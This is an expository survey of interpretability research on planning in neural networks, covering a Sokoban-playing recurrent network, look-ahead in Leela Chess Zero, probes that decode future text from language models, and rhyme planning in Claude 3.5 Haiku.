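They tested the last two by intervention. In 512 levels, they looked for planned pushes that faded after a neighbouring square became negative, then made the negative value positive. This prevented the fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but only 48.9% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other uses. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the kernels that connect the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active.

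### A short plan, step by step

The small level below is a simplified illustration of how these parts work together, not a recording from the network. The player can walk on the open floor above the grid and to its left, and there are walls below it and to its right. The box is on A.

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| A (box) | B | C |
| D | wall | wall |
| E | F | target |

The player has to push the box down twice and then right twice. Pushing it right from A looks just as good at first, since the target is below and to the right, but it leads to C. A box on C has walls to its right and below, so the player could never get it out.

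The next table lists the squares with a planned push in each channel, assuming that plans and negative values both spread one square per update.

| Update | "Box down" channel | "Box right" channel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A, F |
| 2 | A, D | A, B, E, F |
| 3 | A, D | A, B, E, F; negative on C |
| 4 | A, D | A, E, F |
| 5 | A, D | E, F |

At the first update, the box produces planned pushes in both directions from A. The target produces a push to the right from F, because that push would put a box on the target. At the second update, the forward plans reach D and B, and the backward plan reaches E.

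A box pushed down from D lands on E, where the plan is now to push it right, so the two parts form a complete route from the box to the target. The other route reaches C and meets a wall. The negative value there removes the planned push from B at the fourth update and from A at the fifth. In the real network, the "down" channel would also suppress the "right" channel on A, so the bad plan might disappear sooner.

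There is also a wall below E, but the push from D is not pruned, because a kernel that turns corners carries support from the target back through E to that push. B has no support of this kind.

The network must also get the player into position. Its channels for the player's movement copy each planned push to the square where the player has to stand, and add a path for walking there. Other channels pick out the move planned for the player's current square, which becomes the network's next action. After the player makes a push, the new view of the board erases that push from the plan.

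### Planning, with only some of the features of search

There is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them, two of the requirements that Bush and colleagues set for planning. How it evaluates its plans is less clear.

In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues tentatively concluded that the network did not search. They found no representation of how good each plan was, and the benefit of extra time was unrelated to how much work a standard search program needed on the same level. However, the later study showed that competing routes can be active at once and that the network suppresses the losing ones. This is a limited kind of search, in which the network generates alternatives and discards some of them, but nobody has shown that it scores complete plans and compares them.

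The network also doesn't always choose the route that the reward favours. Each step carries a penalty, so the network should choose shorter routes, and it usually does. To find out why, Taufeeque and colleagues set up a level with one route of 13 squares and another of 7, and wrote most of both into the network's memory. When each route had two squares left to fill in, the network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter had two, it chose the shorter one. So it seems to favour a route that connects early and strongly, and it usually chooses short routes because they have fewer squares to fill in.

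The same study describes the network as an example of mesa-optimisation, which for Hubinger and colleagues requires both search and an explicit objective. The researchers argue that values in the path channels act partly as a measure of how good a push is. This interpretation is reasonable, but the objective is spread across rules for extending, weakening and suppressing routes, so whether it counts as explicit depends on how strictly one reads the definition. The objective's mismatch with the reward is harmless here because the network still puts boxes on targets.

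The extension kernels are also part of a world model in the stronger sense, because they encode where a push moves a box. Together with the negative values at walls, they represent which pushes are possible. A full model of Sokoban would also predict the whole board after a series of moves, including how one box's new position affects the others, but the researchers have not shown that the network can do this. The decoded plans sometimes change to avoid conflicts between boxes, so the network must have some information about these effects, but its source is unclear.

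### What the network suggests about reuse

The evidence on content reuse is mixed. The network represents present and planned things on the same map, so its memory at each square holds information about both. But it represents a planned push mostly in different channels from those for targets, boxes and the player. A probe trained on the present positions of boxes might therefore fail on their planned positions, but these studies did not include that test.

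The experiment that erased stored values is more relevant to whether planning reuses the machinery of memory. The network depends heavily on information that its path channels carry from one step to the next, so it holds its plan in memory. This resembles working memory more than episodic memory. But the experiment didn't include a separate memory task, so it can't show whether the same channels would also help the network remember something unrelated to its plan.

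### What remains unexplained

The description of the kernels is partly an average. Many individual kernels have the expected pattern, but most are shifted or include an extra square or two. The network sometimes pushes one box a few times, switches to another and then returns to the first, which saves walking. Taufeeque and colleagues can't yet explain how it decides when to switch. They also can't explain why moving the player by one square, or slightly changing an obstacle, sometimes changes the chosen plan for no apparent benefit.

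Understanding the mechanism did let the researchers predict and partly correct a failure. They adapted the network to boards larger than those it was trained on, and it failed on zigzag levels bigger than 15 by 15 squares. The planned pushes faded as the route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update the network's memory by 1.2 let it solve these levels up to 25 by 25 squares. With larger factors, the plans could become chaotic or get stuck on a wrong route. The fix is good evidence for the account because it follows from how the network extends its plans and required no retraining.

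Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting points, also developed path channels and extension kernels, and most showed the same pattern of inhibition between directions. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in versions with different numbers of layers and updates, in a non-recurrent network, and in a network that plays a simple version of Pac-Man. The non-recurrent network matters most because it suggests that planning doesn't require memory that lasts from one move to the next.

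All of these networks still process their surroundings as a grid. Sokoban suits them unusually well because a push affects only nearby squares and every plan has a visible start and finish. Bush and colleagues leave open whether other kinds of networks learn to plan in less convenient environments. Even chess would be hard to plan one square at a time, because a rook can cross the board in a single move.

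## Does a chess network consider future moves in a single pass?

The Sokoban network extends its plans from square to square over many updates. The chess network inside Leela Chess Zero makes only one pass per board, but its attention heads can connect distant squares directly.

The full engine searches many lines of play on simulated boards and uses the network to help choose which moves to explore. Jenner and colleagues left out this search and studied the network alone, which takes one board and gives a probability for every legal move. A slightly smaller Leela network playing without search earned a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best human players.

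Leela's training was less neutral about planning than the Sokoban network's, because Leela learned to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version of the engine. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) describes similar training for a newer Leela network. The designers also supplied some of the geometry of chess by specifying in the input which squares a piece could reach from each square in one move. But nothing in the network's design makes it consider a sequence of moves.

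The network scores each move using only its final activations on the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) recommends this kind of output partly because it makes a chess network easier to interpret. This output design also led Jenner and colleagues to hypothesize that Leela might store information about future moves on the squares involved in those moves.

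### Choosing puzzles that need look-ahead

Jenner and colleagues selected positions where Leela would probably need to look ahead, because they didn't expect it to do so on every board. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a recorded best line of play for both sides. They discarded a puzzle if a much weaker network assigned more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves.

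Jenner and colleagues also required Leela to give each of those moves a probability of at least 50%, because if Leela failed a puzzle, they wouldn't know which of many wrong lines to look for. Finally, the opponent's reply had to be fairly predictable. About 22,500 puzzles remained.

They also used the weaker network to choose altered boards for activation patching. For each puzzle, they generated a few hundred boards, each by adding or removing a pawn or moving one other piece. They picked a change that made Leela stop choosing the winning move but barely affected the weaker network. This helps isolate whatever Leela does that the weaker network can't.

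### One puzzle, square by square

In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where Black has to capture it with a pawn. The capture opens a line to Black's king, and White's rook moves from d4 to h4 to give checkmate. The altered board differs on h6, which the rook's attack has to cross.

The researchers patched activations from the altered board into Leela's run on the original one, one square and one layer at a time. The square where patching did the most damage changed as the computation progressed:

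| Layers | Most important square | Its role in the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Early | h6 | The two boards differ here |
| Middle | h4 | The rook lands here two turns later |
| Late | g6 | The knight lands here now |

The first and last rows are unsurprising, because the altered square is the only difference in the input and the network computes its answer partly from g6. But h4, which plays no part in the knight's move, matters because of what the rook can do there later.

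The same pattern held on average. The researchers measured damage in log odds, which for a move with probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Patching the landing square of the player's next move, two turns ahead, reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88 in layer 10, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most damaging of the 61 remaining squares in each puzzle reduced them by an average of 0.55, enough to lower a move's probability from 50% to 37%.

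Patching the landing square of the opponent's reply had no comparable effect when that square differed from the player's. The researchers don't know why, but they suggest that the reply may be obvious in these puzzles. They found similar results overall when they measured Leela's estimate of its chance of winning instead of its choice of move. This evidence is useful but not independent, because both outputs come from the same main network.

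### How information moves between squares

If h4 holds information about the rook's future move, some part of the network has to carry it to g6. Jenner and colleagues patched each of Leela's 360 attention heads separately, and L12H12 had by far the largest average effect. This head often copies information from the later move's landing square to the current move's.

A head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. The researchers zeroed only the weight connecting those two landing squares. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 weights together had a much smaller effect. But zeroing the single weight had little effect in most puzzles, so Leela must have other ways to use information about later moves.

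Other heads follow the way pieces move. The researchers identified 22 heads that mostly connect squares a knight's move apart, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. They suspected that Leela uses these heads to work out what a piece would do after its future move. (Whether this is reuse in the sense that matters for memory is a separate question.)

To test this, they blocked information leaving the later move's landing square, but only in the heads for the piece that would land there (in the example, the rook heads at h4). They left open the connection to the square the piece came from, so that Leela could still represent the move. In 60% of puzzles with longer lines, the log odds of the correct first move fell by at least 1.5. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect. This is stronger evidence than a general loss of performance, because the effect depended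 on blocking both the right square and the heads for the right kind of piece.

### Reading the later move

Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe to identify the later move. The probe receives the landing square of the current move and scores every square on the board as a possible landing square for the next one. If **h**₁ is the list of activations on the current landing square and **h**ᵧ is the list on a candidate square *y*, the score is

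score(*y*) = (*U***h**ᵧ) · (*V***h**₁) + *c*

where training sets *U*, *V* and *c*. The form copies the way an attention head decides which squares to connect.

The probe predicted the correct square in 92% of puzzles it had not trained on, compared with 15% for probes trained on a copy of Leela with random weights, so it wasn't working out the move from the raw board by itself. However, the 92% applies only to puzzles that Leela solves and that have one predictable line. It doesn't estimate how often Leela represents its next move in an ordinary game.

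### Looking ahead or recognising a pattern

A reader of Jenner's post about the research objected that Leela might recognise patterns that span several moves. For instance, it could learn that a knight move to g6 is often good when the king is in the corner, another piece guards its escape square and a rook can reach the open file. Such a pattern would also involve h4, so showing that h4 is important doesn't rule out this explanation. Removing puzzles that a weaker network could solve helps only partly, because a larger network can store more patterns.

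*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* provides some evidence against the idea that the network relies on a collection of separate patterns. Cruz studied the same network on longer puzzles and found that L12H12 responds to certain relationships between squares. It is most active when the opponent captures the piece that has just moved and the player's next move lands elsewhere, and least active when the player immediately recaptures. This was broadly true whether the exchange came at the start of the line or later, although a few types of puzzle didn't fit.

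Cruz concludes that the experiments can't definitively separate planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The two also overlap. If Leela represents the rook's move to h4 and uses it to choose the knight's move, it is looking ahead, even if it learned the whole combination as a unit. It remains uncertain how well this would work in positions unlike those in training. Cruz suggests testing networks on chess with slightly different rules, which would make some memorised combinations useless.

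Patching can also mislead. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines another chess transformer that plays without search. The paper reports a direction in the model's activations that represents pins, in which a piece can't move without exposing its king. Changing activations along this direction altered the model's evaluation, but two control tests, one using a direction for a broader concept, revealed problems with interpreting that change. Jenner and colleagues' comparisons with other squares and pieces reduce the risk of being misled but don't remove it.

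### How far ahead Leela looks

Cruz also found information about moves four and six turns ahead. Probes were less accurate for more distant moves, and at six turns they were only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the landing square of a move six turns ahead had a small effect in most types of puzzle, so six turns is probably close to the limit of how far Leela looks ahead.

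Different kinds of puzzle also depend on different heads. L12H12 matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. This difference extends the first result, but makes it less likely that the network uses a single, general look-ahead procedure.

Newer Leela networks can solve quite long puzzles in a single pass per board. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, BT4, solved 99.6% of puzzles with checkmate in one move, 89.0% with checkmate in three and 70.7% with checkmate in five. We would expect this decline if the network looked ahead less reliably at greater distances, but also if it recognized learned patterns, because longer patterns are rarer and harder to learn. We can't tell from the scores alone which it does.

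### One line or several

Each of Jenner and colleagues' main experiments follows a single line of play. A network could look ahead without search by examining one promising line and, if it looked bad, falling back on a generally safe move. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, but the team had only anecdotal evidence of this.

Cruz tested it with puzzles in which Leela's output was split between two first moves, each with a predictable reply and follow-up. The player's four moves across the two lines had to land on four different squares, and the best line couldn't end in checkmate. Only 609 of about four million Lichess puzzles qualified.

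Patching the first landing square of one line made Leela favour the other, as it would in any network choosing between two moves. Patching the landing square of one line's later move often had the same effect, which is more informative because it shows that information about the later moves of both lines can influence the choice within one pass. The attention head L12H12 also seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

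The evidence is limited because the effects were small and the reported groups contained only 36 to 111 puzzles. The probabilities of all moves also have to add up to 100%, so lowering one move's probability raises the combined probability of the others. The experiment shows that Leela can represent two futures at once, but not that it compares them before the output stage.

Lin and colleagues looked for signs that BT4 considers lines of play in parallel by re-expressing its attention heads and other components as sparse features. For each of Leela's two top moves, they found the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features, or 7% of the combined total. Silencing a feature affected other features in the same move's set much more than features in the other move's set.

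This suggests that BT4 processes candidate moves largely in parallel. But two moves usually involve different pieces and squares, so their features would differ even if the network never considered what came next. The overlap in features rose to 14% when both moves started from the same square, which fits this simpler explanation. There is some evidence that Leela considers several lines, but it is much weaker than the evidence that it looks ahead along one line. Nobody has shown the network repeatedly generating and rejecting lines as the outer engine does.

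### Finding the right move and then rejecting it

In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed the activations from each of Leela's layers directly to the network's output stage to see which move ranked highest at that point. In one puzzle, the top-ranked move changed from a simple capture to a check, then to a quiet rook move, and only at the end to the winning knight sacrifice. The Sokoban network refines a visible route, whereas Leela's ranking of moves has almost no correlation with its final ranking until the last few layers.

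Sometimes an intermediate layer favours the winning move but the final output doesn't. Sandmann and colleagues call these cases forgotten puzzles, and found 8,648 of them using filters like those in the original study. They required Leela to find the rest of the line once the first move had been played, which makes it less likely that the intermediate layer favoured that move by chance.

They then repeated Jenner and colleagues' three main tests on these failures. The landing square of the later move was still unusually important, L12H12 still carried information back from it, and a probe could identify it with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. This confirms that the original findings extend to puzzles Leela gets wrong, but the tests used the same network, so they don't show whether the findings hold in others.

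Leela seemed to reject the winning moves because they looked risky. About 87% of the forgotten puzzles involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. When the researchers steered the network to be less sensitive to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led Leela to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had previously solved.

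Lin and colleagues describe a similar failure in BT4. The network could checkmate in one move but gave that move a probability of only 29%, less than it gave a pawn capture. Silencing a single feature that marked one of its own pawns, which played no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the checkmating move to 91%.

The training objective doesn't seem to be responsible. Sandmann and colleagues ran the forgotten puzzles through the search that produces Leela's training data, and it devoted an average of 93% of its visits to the correct move. A preference for safe moves probably helps in most games but hurts in these positions. A researcher who finds look-ahead in a network therefore still needs to check whether the network acts on it.

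### A decoder that found no plans

Another experiment searched for whole future positions in an AlphaZero chess network, which has a different design. The researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct the current board from the network's early activations, then applied it to later layers. If the network represented planned positions in the same form as the current one, the decoder should have produced those positions. Instead, it mostly produced the current board with a few pieces added or missing at random. Some boards showed a legal queen move, but not consistently.

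The method had worked on small networks trained on the Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die by fixed rules. The decoded grids closely matched the true intermediate states. However, the researchers had trained those networks in a way that encouraged them to represent early and late states in the same way, and the chess network had no such training.

A network may be planning even if a decoder finds no plan, because the plan may be in a form the decoder can't detect. Leela seems to store information about a future move on the move's landing square, and might never represent the full board that would result. A network could also mix several possible futures in the same activations, or encode planned pieces differently from those on the current board. Jenner's team also considered probing for future boards, but found it hard to decide what such a probe should predict.

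The negative result is more relevant to content reuse. It is weak evidence that this network doesn't represent whole planned positions with the code it uses for the present board. It provides little evidence about whether single planned moves share a code with present ones, and the experiments on Leela didn't test that either.

### How far the claim extends

Jenner and colleagues kept only 2.5% of the puzzles they started with. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent captures the piece that has just moved, compared with 47% before filtering. The effects were generally weaker in the other puzzles, and for L12H12 the main comparison reversed, because removing the single weight between the two landing squares did less damage than removing all the others. The study therefore shows that Leela looks ahead in some difficult tactical positions, especially after sacrifices, but not how much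 of its strength in ordinary games comes from look-ahead.

Jenner, speaking personally, considers the results "only mildly useful for AI safety". Jenner thinks Leela is unlikely to contain the kind of general search with an explicit objective that worries safety researchers, because any search it learned would be specific to chess and might not include a representation of the goal of winning. The team also found it surprisingly easy to gather evidence of look-ahead without learning much about the algorithm behind it. Safety researchers would probably need to know more, including what goal the network pursues and when its look-ahead will determine its actions.

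## When can future text be decoded from a language model that is not planning?

Hanna and Ameisen argue that finding future text in a language model's activations isn't enough to show planning. Their example is a model that always outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. At the "2", a probe could probably predict the "6" from the model's activations, but the model has planned nothing, because each number follows from the last. A probe can find future text for at least three reasons other than planning.

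Future text may be decodable because it is predictable from the input. If a story begins at a pond, a duck is a good guess for the next animal, and a probe that detects the pond will often predict the duck correctly. When a model picks the most likely token at every step, the prompt determines the whole response, so anyone with a copy of the model could predict it from the input. A fair test therefore compares the probe with an equally simple predictor that sees only the input, as in the Sokoban research.

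A flexible enough probe may also compute the answer itself, by reading the "2" and learning to add four. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* avoids this problem in one experiment by training linear probes to predict sin(10*x*), where *x* is a random number in the input. The correlation between *x* and sin(10*x*) is almost zero, so a linear probe can decode the sine only if the network has already computed it.

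Finally, the model may hold the information without using it, just as a rat's replay may trace a path without guiding its choice. Ma and Rui's rhyme experiment seems to include two such models. Ma and Rui call the information "planning-compatible", a useful term because it leaves open whether the model plans.

### Preparing for later words, or leaving useful traces

A model may also use information later without having computed it for that purpose. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* distinguishes two hypotheses:

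- **Pre-caching.** The model computes something now because it will help with later tokens, even if it is useless for the next one.
- **Breadcrumbs.** The features that help most with the next token also happen to help with later ones.

For example, after "The chef", a representation of cooking might help a model predict "chopped" and then help it predict "onions".

Pre-caching can arise because of how training works. Let ℓᵢ be the model's error when it predicts the token after position *i*. Later positions can read the activations at position *i*, so ordinary training adjusts the computation there to reduce

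ℓᵢ + ℓᵢ₊₁ + … + ℓₙ

The researchers also trained "myopic" models by adjusting the computation at position *i* to reduce only ℓᵢ. Later positions can still read the activations from position *i*, but those activations are not trained to improve later predictions. If a myopic model does much worse than an ordinary one, pre-caching must be valuable for the task.

They first tried a task designed to require pre-caching. A small transformer received a random number *x* at each position and usually had to output that number, but sometimes had to output the sum of sin(10*x*) over the previous ten numbers. Such a small network struggles to compute ten sines at once, but it can easily compute one at each position and add them up later. The ordinary network learned to do this even when it needed the sum only 1% of the time, which meant any particular sine had a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being used.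 Its error was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always outputs zero.

Ordinary text gave a different result. The researchers trained small GPT-2 models from scratch and measured their prediction error, for which lower is better:

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.28 |
| Myopic training | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier positions | 5.33 |

Access to earlier positions reduced the ordinary model's error by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much. So a model of this size can get most of the benefit of earlier text from breadcrumbs. In the same comparison with Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between ordinary and myopic models mostly grew with size. But the Pythia models had ordinary training before the experiment, so part of the gap may come from having to undo that training.

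These results date from 2024, and the models were tiny by current standards. Hanna and Ameisen later used a different method on models with up to 14 billion parameters and also found that planning increased with model size.

The pre-caching and breadcrumbs hypotheses don't correspond neatly to planning and its absence. The network that stored sines was pre-caching, but it represented no later action. A model that represents "accountant" and therefore writes "an" uses that representation to choose its next word, which would count as a breadcrumb, even though Hanna and Ameisen consider it planning. The myopic experiment therefore measures how much a model benefits from preparing for later tokens, which is only indirect evidence about how much it plans.

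### The next few tokens

In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested how much the activations at a single token and layer reveal about the next several tokens in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York". The researchers copied the activations for "in" into a run on an unrelated prompt, which they had optimised to bring out information about later tokens, and checked whether the model would again write "New York".

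At the best layer, this method correctly predicted the token after next more than 48% of the time. A baseline that used only how often pairs of tokens occur together scored 20.1%, and linear probes on the same layer scored about 25%. Most of the information was therefore in a form that the model's later layers could use but a linear probe could not.

The run on the unrelated prompt also received the tokens in between, which makes the 48% less impressive. It already had "New" when it had to produce "York". The test also included only places where GPT-J had correctly predicted the next token. Accuracy was 95% when the model was at least 90% confident of its next token, but only 26% when it was less than 30% confident. This suggests that future text is easiest to decode where it is most predictable, as we would expect even without planning.

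Moving activations between runs is an intervention, but it tests something different from the patching experiments on Leela. It shows that the copied activations can help produce "York" in a new context. It doesn't show that GPT-J had selected "York" before writing "New", or that its choice of "New" depended on "York".

### Properties of a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained small non-linear probes on a model's activations at the end of a prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the coming response:

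- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which multiple-choice answer the model would give after explaining its reasoning
- whether its answer to a difficult question would be correct
- whether its verdict on a factual claim would match the truth

The probes did better than random guessing on the last four properties, and their predictions of length and reasoning steps correlated with the true values. They still worked, though less well, on datasets they weren't trained on. They also predicted a response's length much better than the model did when asked to estimate it. Dong and colleagues conclude that the models plan at least part of a response in advance, but leave open whether the information the probes decode influences what the models write.

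Random guessing is a weak comparison, because the prompt contains many clues about the response. Hard maths problems need more steps than easy ones, and a request for an essay leads to a longer answer than a request for a date. The probe for correct answers can predict that a model will get a medical question wrong, but the model presumably has no plan to get it wrong. The probe may just be detecting that the question is hard.

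Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and added an intervention. They gave models the first sentence of a story, asked for a second sentence that introduced an animal, and kept the four most common animals. Their probes did well on some models, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3 8B, which was also in the original study. For the intervention, they paired prompts that had led to different animals and replaced the activations at the end of one prompt, in every layer, with those from the other.

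If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases, and in most cases the animal didn't change. This is good evidence that the probes had mostly found information the models didn't depend on at that position. It doesn't rule out a plan elsewhere, since a model can still read the rest of the prompt while it writes. Hanna and Ameisen doubt there was one, partly because the words before the animal were usually generic, such as "a small, curious", which fits a mouse as well as a fox.

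### The next paragraph

In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried to decode whole paragraphs from Llama 3.2 3B. They took the model's activations at the break between two paragraphs and used two methods to reconstruct the second. One method copied the activations into a run with no other text and let the model write. The other used a linear map to turn the activations into a numerical summary, which a separate program turned into text.

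The researchers scored each reconstruction by its similarity in meaning to the paragraph that the model had actually written:

| Source of the reconstruction | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Model with no context | 0.20 |
| Activations copied into an empty run | 0.43 |
| Model with the paragraph's first five tokens | 0.50 |
| Linear map from the activations | 0.55 |
| Model with all the earlier text | 0.82 |

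So the activations at the break were about as informative as the next five tokens. They revealed much more about the topic than the details. The linear map produced text on at least a related subject 76% of the time, but its text shared details and some supporting facts only 3% of the time.

Pochinkov and colleagues define planning as the presence of decodable information about future content. By that definition, a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 is planning, because its later outputs can be decoded in advance. They acknowledge that a complex probe might infer plans that the model doesn't have, but simple probes can also predict future text from clues in earlier text. A model with no context is a weak baseline because it has no information about the document's topic. A better baseline would predict the next paragraph from the topic of the previous text.

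They also tested when information about the next paragraph appears, using Gemma 2 9B and 20 pairs of topics. They copied activations from tokens around the paragraph break and let the model continue from each. The similarity of its text to the second topic averaged 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it. The researchers take this as moderate evidence that the model concentrates on the current paragraph. But a model continuing from the middle of a paragraph would naturally finish that paragraph first, even if it had already stored the next topic, so the method could easily miss an early plan.

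### How far ahead, and how many routes

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, point out that a probe's score depends partly on how powerful the probe is. They instead compressed activations into a small set of codes and measured the mutual information between the codes from different parts of a model's computation:

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

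The mutual information between two codes is zero if knowing one reveals nothing about the other. If there are two equally common codes and they always match, it is one bit. The program that produced the codes was trained to reconstruct activations, not to predict anything, so its training did not reward learning the model's task. This avoids the problem of a probe that works out the answer itself, but the future may still be predictable from the input, and the model may not use the information.

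The researchers trained small transformers on different tasks, then measured the mutual information between each model's activations before its first output and its state at each later token. In an artificial language with strict grammatical rules, the mutual information was highest for the next token and fell to about a fifth of that level ten tokens later. In a task where the model had to find a path between two points in a network, it stayed high along the path. On short paths, the early activations had more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. This would be consistent with the model working backward from the goal, but the second point might also be easier to infer from the list of connections in the prompt.

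Each path-finding puzzle contained two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and the three paths shared no intermediate points. When a model solved a short puzzle, its early activations shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path it didn't choose as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was only 1.45. Similar models trained to predict several tokens at once had ratios of 6.3 on short paths and 1.8 on longer ones.

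The decoy makes this more convincing than a comparison with chance, because it suggests that the model had partly worked out which paths were correct. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues call this "branch awareness". Branch awareness is weaker than evidence of search, since mutual information can't show that the model compared the two paths or that the unused one affected its choice. They also say that their scores are useful for comparisons within a task but don't directly measure planning.

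### Planning or improvisation

Nainani and colleagues propose two criteria for telling whether a model plans a later token or improvises it when the time comes. Both concern features in the model's activations before it writes the next token:

- **Future-token encoding.** The feature promotes the later token. When the researchers pass the feature's direction straight to the model's output stage, that token is among the highest ranked.
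- **Precursor influence.** Suppressing the feature changes the next token, changes at least one token between it and the later one, and removes the later token from the output.

A feature that meets both criteria counts as planning. A feature that promotes the later token but has an effect only just before that token appears counts as improvisation. The researchers label features that promote no future token "neither" and ambiguous cases "can't say", such as when suppression makes the model write nonsense. In the list of even numbers, a feature for "6" might already be active at the "2", but if suppressing it there had no effect on the "4", the model would be improvising.

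They applied these criteria to Gemma-2-2B, a model with two billion parameters, on 60 programming tasks that its instruction-tuned version could solve. They classified 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. One task was to sort pairs by their second value. The model wrote a comma, which introduced a sorting rule that would later need a "1". When the researchers suppressed features that promoted "1", the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and the program failed. The model improvised on a rhyming prompt for which another team had reported planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

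The criteria improve on decoding because they require the future token to affect what comes before it. But some of the examples are doubtful. In another task, the model needed the formula *n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)/6, and the researchers traced its plan for the "2" to a first-layer feature at the word "find" in the instructions. The model has done very little processing by that point, so this feature is unlikely to represent a decision about the formula. The researchers acknowledge that some features meet both criteria even though only one of the ten tokens each feature promotes most is relevant.

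A comparison with the base model, which had no instruction tuning, is more persuasive. The base model solved all 11 improvisation tasks but only 7 of the 13 planning tasks. On the formula task, it had features promoting both the correct "2" and a minus sign from a wrong formula. Suppressing the minus-sign features made it write the correct formula. General disruption rarely improves an answer, so this is better evidence that the features represented competing continuations, although it is a single case.

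### Controls for a decoding claim

A researcher who decodes future text from a language model can use four controls to test explanations other than planning. The table shows how they apply to a probe that predicts the next animal in a story.

| Control | What to do | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Input baseline | Train an equally simple predictor on the words of the prompt | The clues were already in the text |
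| Shuffled labels | Assign the animals to stories at random, then retrain and test the probe | The method produces high scores by chance |
| Held-out combinations | Leave out stories that pair a pond with a fox, then test on them | The probe only learned which animals go with which settings |
| Intervention | Replace the activations with those from another story | The model doesn't use the information |

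Shuffled labels are most useful when researchers try many probes and report the best. With four equally common animals and 120 test stories, guessing gives an average score of 25%, with a standard error of about 4 percentage points. The best of several hundred probes could reach 35% by luck. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels shows how high the best score can get by luck. But a probe on the list of even numbers would pass this test, because the relationship it finds is real. Only the input baseline would show that the probe had learned nothing specific to the model.

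Held-out combinations are a stricter test than a new dataset. Ducks appear near ponds in most story collections, so a probe that had learned only this association might still do well on a new collection. It would fail on a pond story in which the model later introduces a fox.

An intervention needs to reach every place where the model might store the information. If replacing the activations changes the animal in a story from a duck to a fox, the model uses those activations. To show planning, the intervention should also change the words before the animal, for example from "paddled" to "crept".

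## Do language models choose words to fit a later word they have already selected?

A language model that writes "an" before "accountant" may have selected the noun first. Hanna and Ameisen say that a model plans only if it meets two conditions. The first, forward planning, is that a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word after at least one other token. The second, backward planning, is that the same representation also causes the model to write words that lead up to that word.

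Forward planning can occur without backward planning. A model that has read "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" two tokens later. But the next word would be "is" whatever the capital was called, so "Austin" probably plays no part in choosing it. By contrast, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the noun that follows.

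### "Rabbit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence comes from a rhyming couplet. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, in which one feature can contribute to several later layers, and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

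*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the Anthropic team suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The last word changed, and the comparison leading up to "rabbit" disappeared. This looks like both forward and backward planning.

The team also injected features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" one token at a time in the carrot prompt, which had an effect only at the line break.

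Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, points out several gaps in this evidence. The test of different positions used a single poem, and the team didn't report how strongly they steered the model or how likely the injected word was before steering. They found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder missed some or because the model doesn't always plan. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment because Anthropic hasn't released the model's weights, so most later work uses much smaller open models.

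### Choosing "a" or "an"

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is". All five wrote "a" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, but only the largest did as well with "an". The two smallest models always wrote "a", the more common article, so their success with it isn't evidence of planning.

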